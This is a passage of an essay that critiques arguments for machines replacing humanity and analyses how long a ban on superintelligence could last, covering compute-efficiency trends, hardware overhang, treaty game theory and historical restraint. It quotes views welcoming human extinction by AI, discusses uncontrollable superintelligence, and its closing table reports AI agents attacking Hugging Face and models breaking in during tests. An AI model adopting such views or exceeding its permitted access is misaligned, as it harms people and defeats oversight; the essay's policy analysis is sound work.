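Measuring worth by speed of calculation gives absurd results. De Garis estimates that a hand-held machine could eventually process 10^40 bits a second, compared with 10^16 for a brain. If worth rose in proportion, one such machine would matter as much as 10^24 people, and everyone alive today would together be worth less than a hundred-trillionth as much as the machine. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, a single H100 chip already calculates as fast as about 40 human brains, so a firefighter who could save either the chip or 39 people would have to save the chip.

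A more plausible principle is that worth depends on how richly a being can think and feel. Most people believe a human matters more than a mouse for roughly this reason, and a Cosmist can fairly ask why the scale should stop at humans.

The philosopher John Rawls suggested an answer in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that everyone with at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and a plan of life deserves equal justice, however much of that capacity they have. He compared this to a circle, where a point near the edge is just as much inside as the centre. Most people already think about human rights this way. Einstein did not have a stronger right to life than his postman. On this view, a superintelligence could have the same rights as a person, but not the right to replace people.

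Even if the machines mattered more than we do, they would not need to remove us. If there are a trillion trillion stars, machines could leave the Sun to humans and still have all the others. Moravec later proposed that machines seeking unlimited growth should leave for space, which would give the Cosmists nearly everything they want.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a view close to theirs. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes him arguing that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that it would be wrong to restrain it. Elon Musk described a conversation with Page in 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, Musk testified that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would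 be fine as long as AI survived. Musk said Page then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI.

Page's own version may be different. Tegmark's account supports the claim that Page welcomed digital life and opposed restraints, but only Musk describes him accepting everyone's death. Musk runs a rival AI company and told the story to explain why he helped found OpenAI, so he had reasons to make Page sound alarming.

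Speciesism is giving members of one's own species more weight simply because they belong to it. Peter Singer made the term famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he argued that similar interests deserve equal consideration whoever has them. If machines come to have interests, this is a good argument for considering those interests too. But it doesn't justify letting machines kill us, because a human's interest in staying alive also deserves equal consideration. People can therefore refuse to be killed by machines without being speciesist.

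According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also said that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical. This would be true of any machine that could suffer or had a life of its own to lead. But freeing slaves does not require their former owners to die or obey them. At most, Sutton's argument shows that such machines should share the world with us on fair terms, or that people should not build them.

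Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected to ranking minds on a single scale. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that intelligence depends on the problems a creature faces, and that people face problems that come from having human bodies and growing up among other humans. A machine's intelligence, however great, would therefore be alien to most human concerns. He thought people should never give some jobs to computers, even if computers could do them, especially jobs that call for respect, understanding and love.

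If Weizenbaum was right, a greater mind would still lack some of what is valuable in a human one, so replacing people with machines would lose some things of value even if it gained others. An alien intelligence might still have value, just as the life of an octopus may matter although it shares few human concerns.

### Humanity's bad record

The philosopher Eric Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), argues that the best thing people could do is build intelligent machines and then become extinct. He begins with the harm we do to other species, from which he concludes that "humans are asteroids". He cites biologists who thought up to a fifth of all species could disappear within 30 years, and E. O. Wilson's estimate that half could be gone within a century if the destruction continued.

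Dietrich also argues that crimes such as child abuse and rape are partly products of evolution, and that education therefore cannot cure them. He reports that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will be abused or killed, and compares this with monkey groups in which a new dominant male kills the infants of the old one. He wants to build "Homo sapiens 2.0", machines with our art, science and best moral theories but without the impulses behind such crimes. He thinks humanity could then give way to them with some dignity.

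The argument from other species does not require any machines. If people should disappear because they destroy forests, they could disappear without being replaced. Dietrich adds the machines because he wants to keep art and science, but then he has to assume that they will treat nature better than we do. Moravec's successors would not be a safe choice, since he imagines them spreading outward from the Sun and converting lifeless matter into mind. The comparison with asteroids also leaves out some of the good people can do, such as deflecting a real asteroid, which no other species could.

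His account of human vice relies on evolutionary theories that other researchers have strongly disputed, especially those about rape. Even if the theories are correct, people can change evolved behaviour. Historians estimate that the murder rate in England fell more than tenfold between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century, much too quickly for evolution to explain. Laws, courts and customs must have caused most of the decline, and they could reduce violence further.

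Dietrich's plan also seems to rule out killing. One moral truth he would build into the machines is that harming another being is normally wrong, so machines that followed it could not exterminate the people who built them. People would have to choose to die out. Even then, he would need to show that people could not become much better, and that engineers who had failed to improve humans could build reliably good machines.

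### Whether the machines would be conscious

Dietrich considers the objection that his machines might lead dull lives. They would inherit a complete scientific view of the world instead of struggling towards one, and so might never feel the awe that inspires art and discovery. He replies that philosophy would keep them wondering. For instance, because they would be conscious, the nature of consciousness would puzzle them as much as it puzzles us.

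He does not prove that the machines would be conscious, but his proposal depends on it. If they felt nothing, they might still produce paintings and theorems after replacing people, but nobody would be left to enjoy them.

His confidence comes from computationalism, the theory that thinking is a kind of computation. According to the Wall Street Journal essay, the Cheerful Apocalyptics similarly believe that consciousness can exist in silicon as well as in living tissue. They may be right, but that would show only that some machines could be conscious. Plenty of living tissue is not conscious, including a fingernail and probably a cabbage, and many computers might not be either.

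This is a problem for anyone who combines the successor view with the argument from competition. Warwick pointed out that a chess program can win without enjoying chess. Armies and companies would choose machines that win wars and make money, whether or not the machines felt anything. So the machines most likely to replace us may not be the ones that could make our replacement worthwhile.

A supporter could answer that the possible gain is large enough to justify the risk. Suppose a machine civilisation would be a thousand times as valuable as ours if the machines were conscious, and worthless if they were not. Even a 1% chance of consciousness would then give it an expected value ten times ours (1,000 × 0.01).

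But this calculation assumes that people must choose now. If they waited a century to learn more about consciousness, they would lose only a ten-millionth of a future lasting a billion years, whereas they could not undo a mistaken replacement. The calculation also compares only a world of machines with a world of humans, leaving out a world with both. That shared world would have almost all the benefits of the machine world if the machines were conscious, and it would still have people in it if they were not.

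### If nobody can stop it

Sutton told Patel that replacement by AI, or by people whose abilities AI has increased, is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation speaks for all humanity; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at human-level intelligence; and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. The first reason resembles de Garis's point that there is no world state, and the last is Warwick's claim that intelligence determines rank, so Sutton's argument has the same weak points as theirs.

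Patel accepted all four reasons but was still worried. He said that if he had lived in Russia in the early 1900s, he might have wanted change, but he would have asked what kind before supporting it. Even a certain outcome can be bad. Everyone will die eventually, but this is no reason to welcome death next week or for doctors to stop treating pneumonia. If machines are bound to replace us, it still matters whether that happens next year or in a million years, and whether they kill anyone.

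Sutton agrees that some outcomes would be better than others and says people should try to make the future good, but he also wants them to feel positive about it. He describes the universe as passing from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and now to intelligent beings that other beings have designed. In *Experience beats knowledge*, an NUS News report on a talk in Singapore, he says that superintelligent machines will probably take several decades but that the outcome will be an "unalloyed good". More recently, in *The future of AI*, a February talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) argued for decentralised cooperation instead of central control based on fear. In the abstract, he wrote that if AI is the inevitable next step, people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

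According to Slashdot, he also told the Wall Street Journal's essayist that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA". If the machines decided to wipe us out, and we were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK."

The condition in that answer is hard to satisfy, because people on one planet could hardly hold back a universe with so many other stars. Someone would also have to decide what makes a universe best. Sutton asked Patel's listeners to step aside from being human and take the universe's point of view. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had used the same phrase in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), but to argue that one individual's good matters no more than another's. On his view, the good of eight billion people would still count, and killing them would need an enormous justification.

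Sutton gives Patel further reasons not to resist. He thinks humanity's record is poor, though perhaps the best there has been, and that most people have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons. He also considers it rather aggressive to insist that the future turn out as we wish, and would prefer people to focus on their own goals and families. But a woman who wants to see her daughter grow up has the kind of local goal he recommends, and extinction would defeat it. She can also care whether someone uses nuclear weapons even if she has little power over them.

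His most important qualification, that change should be voluntary, is difficult to reconcile with his claim that replacement is inevitable. If people are free to refuse, enough of them might do so to stop it, and their agreement makes no difference if it will happen whatever they do.

It would also be almost impossible for humanity to disappear voluntarily. If 99.9% of people freely decided to have no children or to turn themselves into machines, the remaining 0.1% would still number about eight million and could go on having children. To complete the replacement, someone would have to kill these people, prevent them from having children or change them against their will.

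## How fast the computing power needed for a given ability falls

How long a ban on dangerous AI systems could last depends largely on how fast the computing power needed to build one falls.

### From a billion dollars to a million

Let *h* be the yearly gain in price-performance and *a* the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The two gains multiply, so the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of *h* × *a* each year. The time it takes to fall from *C*₀ to *C*₁ is

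years = ln(*C*₀ ÷ *C*₁) ÷ ln(*h* × *a*),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

For *h*, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, uses Epoch AI's estimate of about 1.3, which means that the same money buys 30% more calculation each year. This is a little slower than the rate Moravec relied on, since a thousandfold gain every twenty years works out at about 1.4 a year. If better methods also cut the calculation needed to a third each year, *a* is 3, and a billion-dollar training run will cost a million dollars after

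ln(1,000) ÷ ln(1.3 × 3) ≈ 6.91 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 5 years.

The table gives the answer for other values of *a*.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Years if hardware improves 1.3 times a year | Years if hardware stops improving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | Never |
| 3 times | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| 10 times | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 20 times | 2.1 | 2.3 |

Better methods therefore threaten a ban much more than faster chips do. Berglas wanted to stop the production of faster chips, but if methods improve threefold a year, doing so would gain only about a year. Stopping all progress in methods would gain about 21 years, so Scher and colleagues have good reason to want limits on research in their treaty.

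The formula gives a time for any ability whose current computing requirement is known. Nobody knows how much computing power the first superintelligence would need, so the formula can't be used to predict when that much will be available.

### The estimate of three times a year

The most widely used figure for algorithmic efficiency comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection.

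They then fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the date. This term represents better methods as an increase in the model's size and in the amount of text it is trained on. Training computation is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of text. So if a year's progress has the same effect as making a model 1.7 times as large and training it on 1.7 times as much text, it is equivalent to using about three times the computation (1.7 × 1.7 ≈ 2.9).

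The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that predicted held-back results well. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, falling to roughly a third each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months. They also found that growth in computing power had contributed more to progress than better methods had.

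The study covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later stages, such as training in reasoning. It also assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out that this assumption is false, and that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, accepted in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that this was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". A recalculation with newer data gave the same central estimate but a wider range, from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

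### Higher estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a wider range of tests, putting 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, which is also the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. To separate the effect of computing power from that of better methods, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the models in each family in the same way but at different sizes, so any difference in ability within a family should come from computing power.

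On this scale, multiplying the computing power by *e* (about 2.7) added 0.168 points. Better methods added 0.297 points a year at the leading edge, so they were worth as much as multiplying computing power by

*e*^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

But the calculation relies on only twelve Llama models, and the result varies widely between the three families. The second family alone gives 4 times a year and the third gives 20. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

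In December 2025 Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft treaty, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten tests. For each level of the index, he listed the models that had reached it with less training computation than any before them, and measured how fast the computation fell. It fell by a factor of about 60 a year in a weighted average across the levels, and by a factor of 16 at the median level.

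As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on the tests, and took about a tenth of the computation to train. At that pace, the training computation needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 40 a year. However, the newer model takes more computation to run because it writes much longer answers, so some of the computation has moved from training to use.

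Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that the method was unreliable because the results for different levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. He first blamed two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both and still got an average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection.

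Shah's other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly tune their models to well-known tests, and the questions sometimes leak into the training data, so newer models may look better than they are. Reasoning models also need less computing power for training because they use more when answering. Scher replied that the cost of use is usually too small to stop a dangerous group, and cited a study in which AI-written attacks on computer systems cost about $24 per success. Shah thought that this would be a good answer for a catastrophically dangerous model but that present models are far from being that dangerous.

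The method is also biased. It picks the model with the least computation at each level of ability, so models whose computation has been underestimated are likely to set the trend. Such errors led an early version of Scher's analysis to give a 200-fold fall a year. He describes 16- to 60-fold as the method's result, but his own estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. Scher and Shah disagreed less than their argument suggests. For the year to September 2026, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall at one level of ability, and Shah forecast about 13-fold. Shah also agreed that a threefold fall a year is too low an estimate.

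Both were discussing how fast other developers catch up with an ability that someone has already reached. Unlike the first developer, these followers know the goal is possible and can train on the leading model's answers. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so developers have none to copy yet. The catch-up rate would show how quickly others could build one after the first, when prevention would already have failed once. The rate matters sooner for weaker systems that could help people build a superintelligence.

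Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the factor is between 2 and 50. He indicated that this was a rough judgment. If hardware improves at the usual rate, the billion-dollar project would cost a million dollars after 2.7 years, with a range of 1.7 to 7 years. The estimates he collected all show fast progress, but many use similar data and have the same flaws.

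### Where the savings come from

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. An efficiency gain of 10 times a year would have made methods about a million times more efficient over that period, but the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho therefore thinks many of the savings in computing power came from something other than a stream of new algorithms.

Better data is probably one reason the computing power needed has fallen. Early developers used whatever text they could collect from the internet, while developers now filter that text and add examples written by other models. Training a small model to imitate a large one can also save a lot of computation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and took only 3% as much computation to train. But this method requires someone to train the larger model first.

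In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that, with data and model size held fixed, algorithms improve by a factor of only about 1.6 a year. At that rate, even with better hardware, the cost of the computing power needed for a given ability would take about nine years to fall from a billion dollars to a million.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of algorithmic improvements by removing them from small models, separately and together. These improvements explained less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, while the usual estimate for 2012 to 2023 was 22,000-fold. Larger training runs may account for much of the rest.

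They then compared the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, with the older LSTM design. To do equally well, an LSTM needed about 6 times as much computation as a transformer at 10^15 FLOP and about 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. By extending such trends to the size of real models, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Most of it came from the move to transformers and the better balance between model size and training text that Chinchilla had demonstrated.

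If this is right, a rich company gains more from new methods than a small group does. The formula assumes that better methods save a million-dollar project as much as a billion-dollar one, so it would overestimate how fast the cost falls, and a ban would last longer than the table suggests. But the evidence is thin. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to models that took 100,000 times as much.

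The formula also sets no lower limit on the computing power needed, although there must be one. Someone who has cut the search for a name in a directory from half a million looks to twenty cannot make another cut that large. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a survey of many kinds of algorithm over several decades. On very large problems, close to half the kinds had hardly improved, while about a quarter had, on average, doubled in efficiency more than once a year. Nobody knows the minimum amount of computation needed to produce a superintelligence, or how far today's methods are from it.

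### Using a model instead of training one

A group that obtains a finished model only has to pay to run it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on a test falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a task that needs $100 of computing today would cost between 10 and 80 cents in three years. The researchers attribute the fall to cheaper hardware, competition and better algorithms, and estimate that the algorithms become about three times as efficient each year.

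Prices per token have fallen faster. Scher's median was a 37-fold fall per year. But a newer model often uses many more tokens to answer the same question, so the price of an answer can fall more slowly than the price per token, or even rise.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the estimate from *The Price of Progress* closely matches two others, the eight-month halving time from 2024 and Amodei's figure of about four times a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the eight-month figure is for training up to 2023, the *Price of Progress* figure is for using finished models, and Amodei's is an executive's guess.

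Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so a group that uses them doesn't have to pay to train its own. In November 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it used its Capabilities Index to put the average lag at about three months. Because the two estimates used different measures, the gap may not have shrunk, but it was short by either measure. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, and Ho thinks better methods, perhaps with some imitation of o1, could explain this.

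For most groups, this lag matters more than the formula. If a company publishes a model that cost a billion dollars to train, others can use it without waiting five years for the cost of training an equally capable one to fall to a million. But a company can choose not to publish its model, and a government can forbid publication.

### Experiments need chips too

Limits on chips could slow the discovery of new methods as well as the training of large models. Barnett tested this by listing 36 improvements to pre-training that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used and estimating how much computing power the original experiments took.

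Limits on computing power would have had to be very tight to prevent these improvements. About half would still have been possible if no researcher had been allowed more than eight H100 chips, or if total computation had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. A quarter of the improvements took almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

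MIRI's treaty would leave up to 16 H100s unmonitored, twice as many as in Barnett's test. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s could do that much in less than two hours. Barnett concludes that limits on computing power need support from other measures, such as laws on research.

However, he counted only the experiments in published papers, and researchers usually try many things that fail. The computation behind each improvement was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than hardware was getting cheaper. If the trend continues to 2028, a typical experiment will use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's treaty would ban training. That limit could then stop many experiments, although it would have had little effect in 2017.

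Counting improvements also treats a minor adjustment as equal to the transformer. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of a University of Chicago team reports that the largest advances have historically taken a lot of computing power to develop and validate. The transformer's first experiments used little computing power, but this is compatible with that finding. If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, a researcher with a few chips could have invented it without learning how valuable it was.

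In a reply to *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, one reader goes further and argues that people would not have done the trial and error behind most clever ideas if the price of computing had never fallen. A new method can look as though it came from thought alone because the published paper leaves out the failed attempts. If this is right, the last column of the table is too pessimistic, because progress in methods would slow when hardware stopped improving.

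### Leaders benefit from efficiency too

Training the most capable models costs more each year, even as older abilities become cheaper to reproduce. If training computation keeps growing about fivefold a year, the largest models of 2030 will take about 3,000 times as much as today's, according to Bengio and colleagues. A dollar buys only about 1.3 times as much computation each year, so developers have to increase their spending almost fourfold annually (5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.8). A group with a fixed budget of a million dollars can train better models every year but falls further behind the leaders.

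In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown explain that greater efficiency lets more people build AI with a given ability, and lets those with plenty of computing power build AI with new abilities. They expect the largest developers to discover dangerous abilities first, which would give governments some time to prepare before smaller groups caught up.

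The warning period helps when people can defend themselves against the danger. If a leading model finds a new way to break into banks, for instance, the banks can repair their software before criminals have a similar model. The warning period helps much less if the new ability is superintelligence, because the first superintelligent system might already be out of control. But if that system is likely to come from one of the largest projects, inspectors should begin with those, which are also the easiest to find.

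### What builds up during a pause

A hardware overhang is computing power that builds up while AI development is held back and can be used at once when development resumes. Suppose governments ban large training runs for five years, but factories keep making chips and the world's stock doubles every year. There will then be 32 times as many chips, so a developer who uses the same share of them as before can train with 32 times as much computation. If researchers also make training methods three times as efficient each year, the methods will be 243 times as efficient after five years. Matching the first new run with the old methods would then take about 7,800 times as much computation as the last run before the ban used (32 × 243).

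Without the pause, AI might have advanced at least as far in those five years, but people would have seen the weaker systems first and could have learned from their mistakes. A badly designed pause therefore delays progress and then makes it more abrupt. In this example, the jump falls from 7,800-fold to 32-fold if research on methods stops too, and almost disappears if chip production also stops.

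The example probably exaggerates the danger. Old chips wear out, and companies would have less reason to buy new ones they could not use for training, although people would still want chips to run existing models. Five extra years could also be very valuable if researchers spent them learning how to control AI. Under the plan Barnett describes in *The Closing Window*, new chips would go only to monitored data centres. This would stop most people from misusing them, but if the treaty collapsed, the governments that owned the data centres could start very large training runs immediately.

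### If AI does the research

All the estimates so far come from a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems took over the research, Good's intelligence explosion might happen without new hardware, because better methods would let the same chips run more AI researchers. Forethought, a research organisation, calls this a "software intelligence explosion".

As in Good's argument, whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes AI researchers six months, and each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many of them. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, every doubling takes six months. If each takes only 1.4 times as much work, the times shrink to about four months, then three, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than two years. If each takes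 four times as much work, the times grow to 12 months, then 24. Researchers can now try to measure how quickly improvements get harder to find, which Good could only assume.

Forethought estimated that efficiency doubles about every six months. It compared the growth in efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers and found that efficiency had probably grown fast enough for progress to accelerate. Ho says that published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration. He thinks many of them are based on too slow a rate of past progress, which makes an explosion look less likely than it should. But they also include savings that may have come from larger training runs rather than from researchers' work, and AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could not repeat that increase in scale.

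Ho doubts there will be an explosion, but he gives about a 15% chance of a roughly 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year. At that rate, the billion-dollar project would cost a million dollars after seven months. Governments would have little time to agree on a lower threshold, let alone find all the smaller clusters it would cover.

Even a very large number of AI researchers would face delays, because a new model can take months to train and experiments have to share the same chips. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell adds that millions of virtual researchers would have to divide their work and combine the results. Progress would therefore not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers.

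So far, the evidence that AI speeds up research is modest. Epoch AI measured how often people working on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed pieces of code that would normally take very high effort. This happened on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. Writing code is only part of research, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested fell short on the rest.

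If AI systems learn to do the rest of the research on training methods, a ban on training would leave a large gap. MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing models, so a company could have thousands of copies work on better training methods without starting a forbidden training run. Inspectors would then need to know what people were using the models for, as well as what they were training on the chips.

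## Whether governments and companies hold back technologies they fear

A ban on superintelligence fails if the governments that sign it would rather cheat, however expensive the machines remain. Vinge and de Garis expected rivalry to make governments prefer cheating. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows under what conditions they would be right.

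### A race with two sets of payoffs

Suppose two rival countries must each decide whether to build a superintelligence or hold back. The table shows one country's scores for the four outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The rival scores them the same way from its own side.

| This country | Its rival | Score if it most wants to win | Score if it most wants both to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
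| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Builds | Builds | 2 | 2 |
| Holds back | Builds | 1 | 1 |

A country whose main goal is to win should build the technology whether or not its rival does. If the rival holds back, building gives the country a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and if the rival builds, it gives 2 instead of 1. The rival reasons the same way, so both build and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty that relies on promises cannot hold because each country gains by breaking it.

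A country that most wants both to hold back has no reason to cheat a rival it trusts. It builds only if it thinks the rival probably will. If the scores are amounts and *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be more than 1/2. But if being left behind would be a disaster worth −8 instead of 1, *p* must be more than 10/11, or about 91%. Two governments that both want restraint can therefore end up racing because neither is sure enough of the other. Inspections help by making them surer.

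Inspections can sometimes restrain even the countries that most want to win. Suppose inspectors have a chance *q* of catching a country that cheats early enough for its rival to start building too, so that the cheater gets 2 instead of 4. Cheating then brings 4 − 2*q* on average, which is less than the 3 from keeping the treaty if *q* is more than 1/2. Scher and Thiergart accept that some governments may see an advantage in breaking an agreement, so they don't want to rely on goodwill. They add that good methods of checking have helped bring about past treaties.

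Vinge and de Garis assume that governments want above all to win the race to build superintelligence. The MIRI researchers assume that governments would prefer mutual restraint once they understood the danger, because a country that builds an uncontrollable machine loses along with everyone else. Barnett concludes that almost any lasting restraint needs international checks. People who welcome machine successors would rather see both countries build the machines than both hold back, so they would not want a treaty to work. Sceptics think the race would not produce a superintelligence.

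Amodei is closer to de Garis than to MIRI on this question. He thinks people can build powerful AI safely and must not let authoritarian states build it first, so he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes this and disagrees with it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. He would resume only if the Chinese government proved determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as he could without losing. In effect, he proposes to find out which scores China has instead of assuming the worst, though the United States would lose part of its lead if China did prove determined to race.

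### Four earlier cases

People have held back feared technologies before. Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, collected examples in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) because she thought AI researchers were too quick to assume that nobody could slow a valuable technology. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering (the deliberate cooling of the climate). In another, American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year.

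Grace looked for cases of restraint, so her list doesn't show how often restraint fails. In 1899 governments at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. In 1911 an Italian airman threw bombs from an aeroplane in Libya. Weapons are also a harder test of restraint than vaccines, because a vaccine gives its owner no power over other countries.

| Technology | What people held back | For how long | Who cheated |
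|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Their spread to more countries | Since 1970, under a treaty | Iraq, Libya and North Korea |
| Biological weapons | Developing, making and storing them | Since 1975, under a treaty | The Soviet Union, on a huge scale |
| Human reproductive cloning | The birth of a cloned child | Since the cloning of Dolly the sheep in the 1990s | Nobody, so far as anyone has shown |
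| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms | July 1974 to February 1975 | Nobody known during the pause |

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Most others have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build them, and accept international inspectors. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme after the Gulf War of 1991, and Libya gave up its programme in 2003. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Cheating is difficult because making plutonium or enriched uranium requires large, expensive plants.

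This restraint began only after the first race was over. The United States built the bomb partly out of fear that Germany would get one first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had no serious programme, but almost all his colleagues stayed. This history strongly supports De Garis's argument. Only nine of more than 190 countries have nuclear weapons, which is a success by Kennedy's standard, but a similar limit on superintelligence would fail if the first one built escaped human control.

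The Soviet Union sponsored and signed the treaty banning biological weapons, then violated it. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, partly because germs are unreliable weapons and the United States already had nuclear ones. The treaty came into force in 1975 without any inspectors, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

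Ken Alibek, who helped to run the Soviet programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. If his superiors also believed it, inspections might have saved the treaty, though some of them may just have wanted the weapons. The United States held back for two decades while the Soviet Union built biological weapons, which should have been the worst outcome in the table for the United States. But it came to little harm, because the weapons were not decisive.

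Human cloning needs no rare materials, but there is little to gain from it, since parents would get a much younger twin of somebody else. The method was also very wasteful. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Many countries forbid human cloning, yet the United States has no federal law against it and nobody has produced a cloned child there either. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a similar taboo against gene-edited babies, announcing in 2018 the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A court sent him to prison for three years, but he had needed only a small team and ordinary laboratory equipment.

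The recombinant DNA pause most resembles what AI companies did in 2026, because the researchers imposed it on themselves. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked other biologists to stop certain experiments until they understood the hazards. Seven months later, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules but put off the most dangerous experiments. The American government issued guidelines in 1976. The next year, a University of California team trying to copy the insulin gene used DNA that the authorities had not yet approved, then destroyed the result and started again. By 1982 a company was selling insulin made by bacteria. The pause gave researchers time to write rules, and few of them had wanted to abandon the technology.

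Restraint has lasted where cheating required scarce materials and visible factories, as with nuclear weapons, or would have gained little, as with cloning. Biological weapons are easy to hide, and a government that wanted them badly enough built them. A large AI project today is closer to a nuclear weapons programme, because it needs chips and data centres that inspectors could find. But the gain from cheating could be greater than in any of these cases, and tracking chips can help enforce a treaty only while dangerous systems require a lot of them.

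### The companies' pauses

Anthropic's safety policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped this commitment, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A company that fears being second would behave this way, since it loses least by pausing when it is well ahead.

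On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a joint statement, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The number later rose to 1,171. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone at once. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but do not ask it to use them yet.

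Then the companies began to pause.

| Announced | Company | What it stopped | How long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training aimed at its next releases | Two weeks | Its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face, and signs of dangerous hacking ability in Astra |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks | Break-ins by its models during tests |
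| September | OpenAI | Training and much of the internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | A research model's access to the internet |
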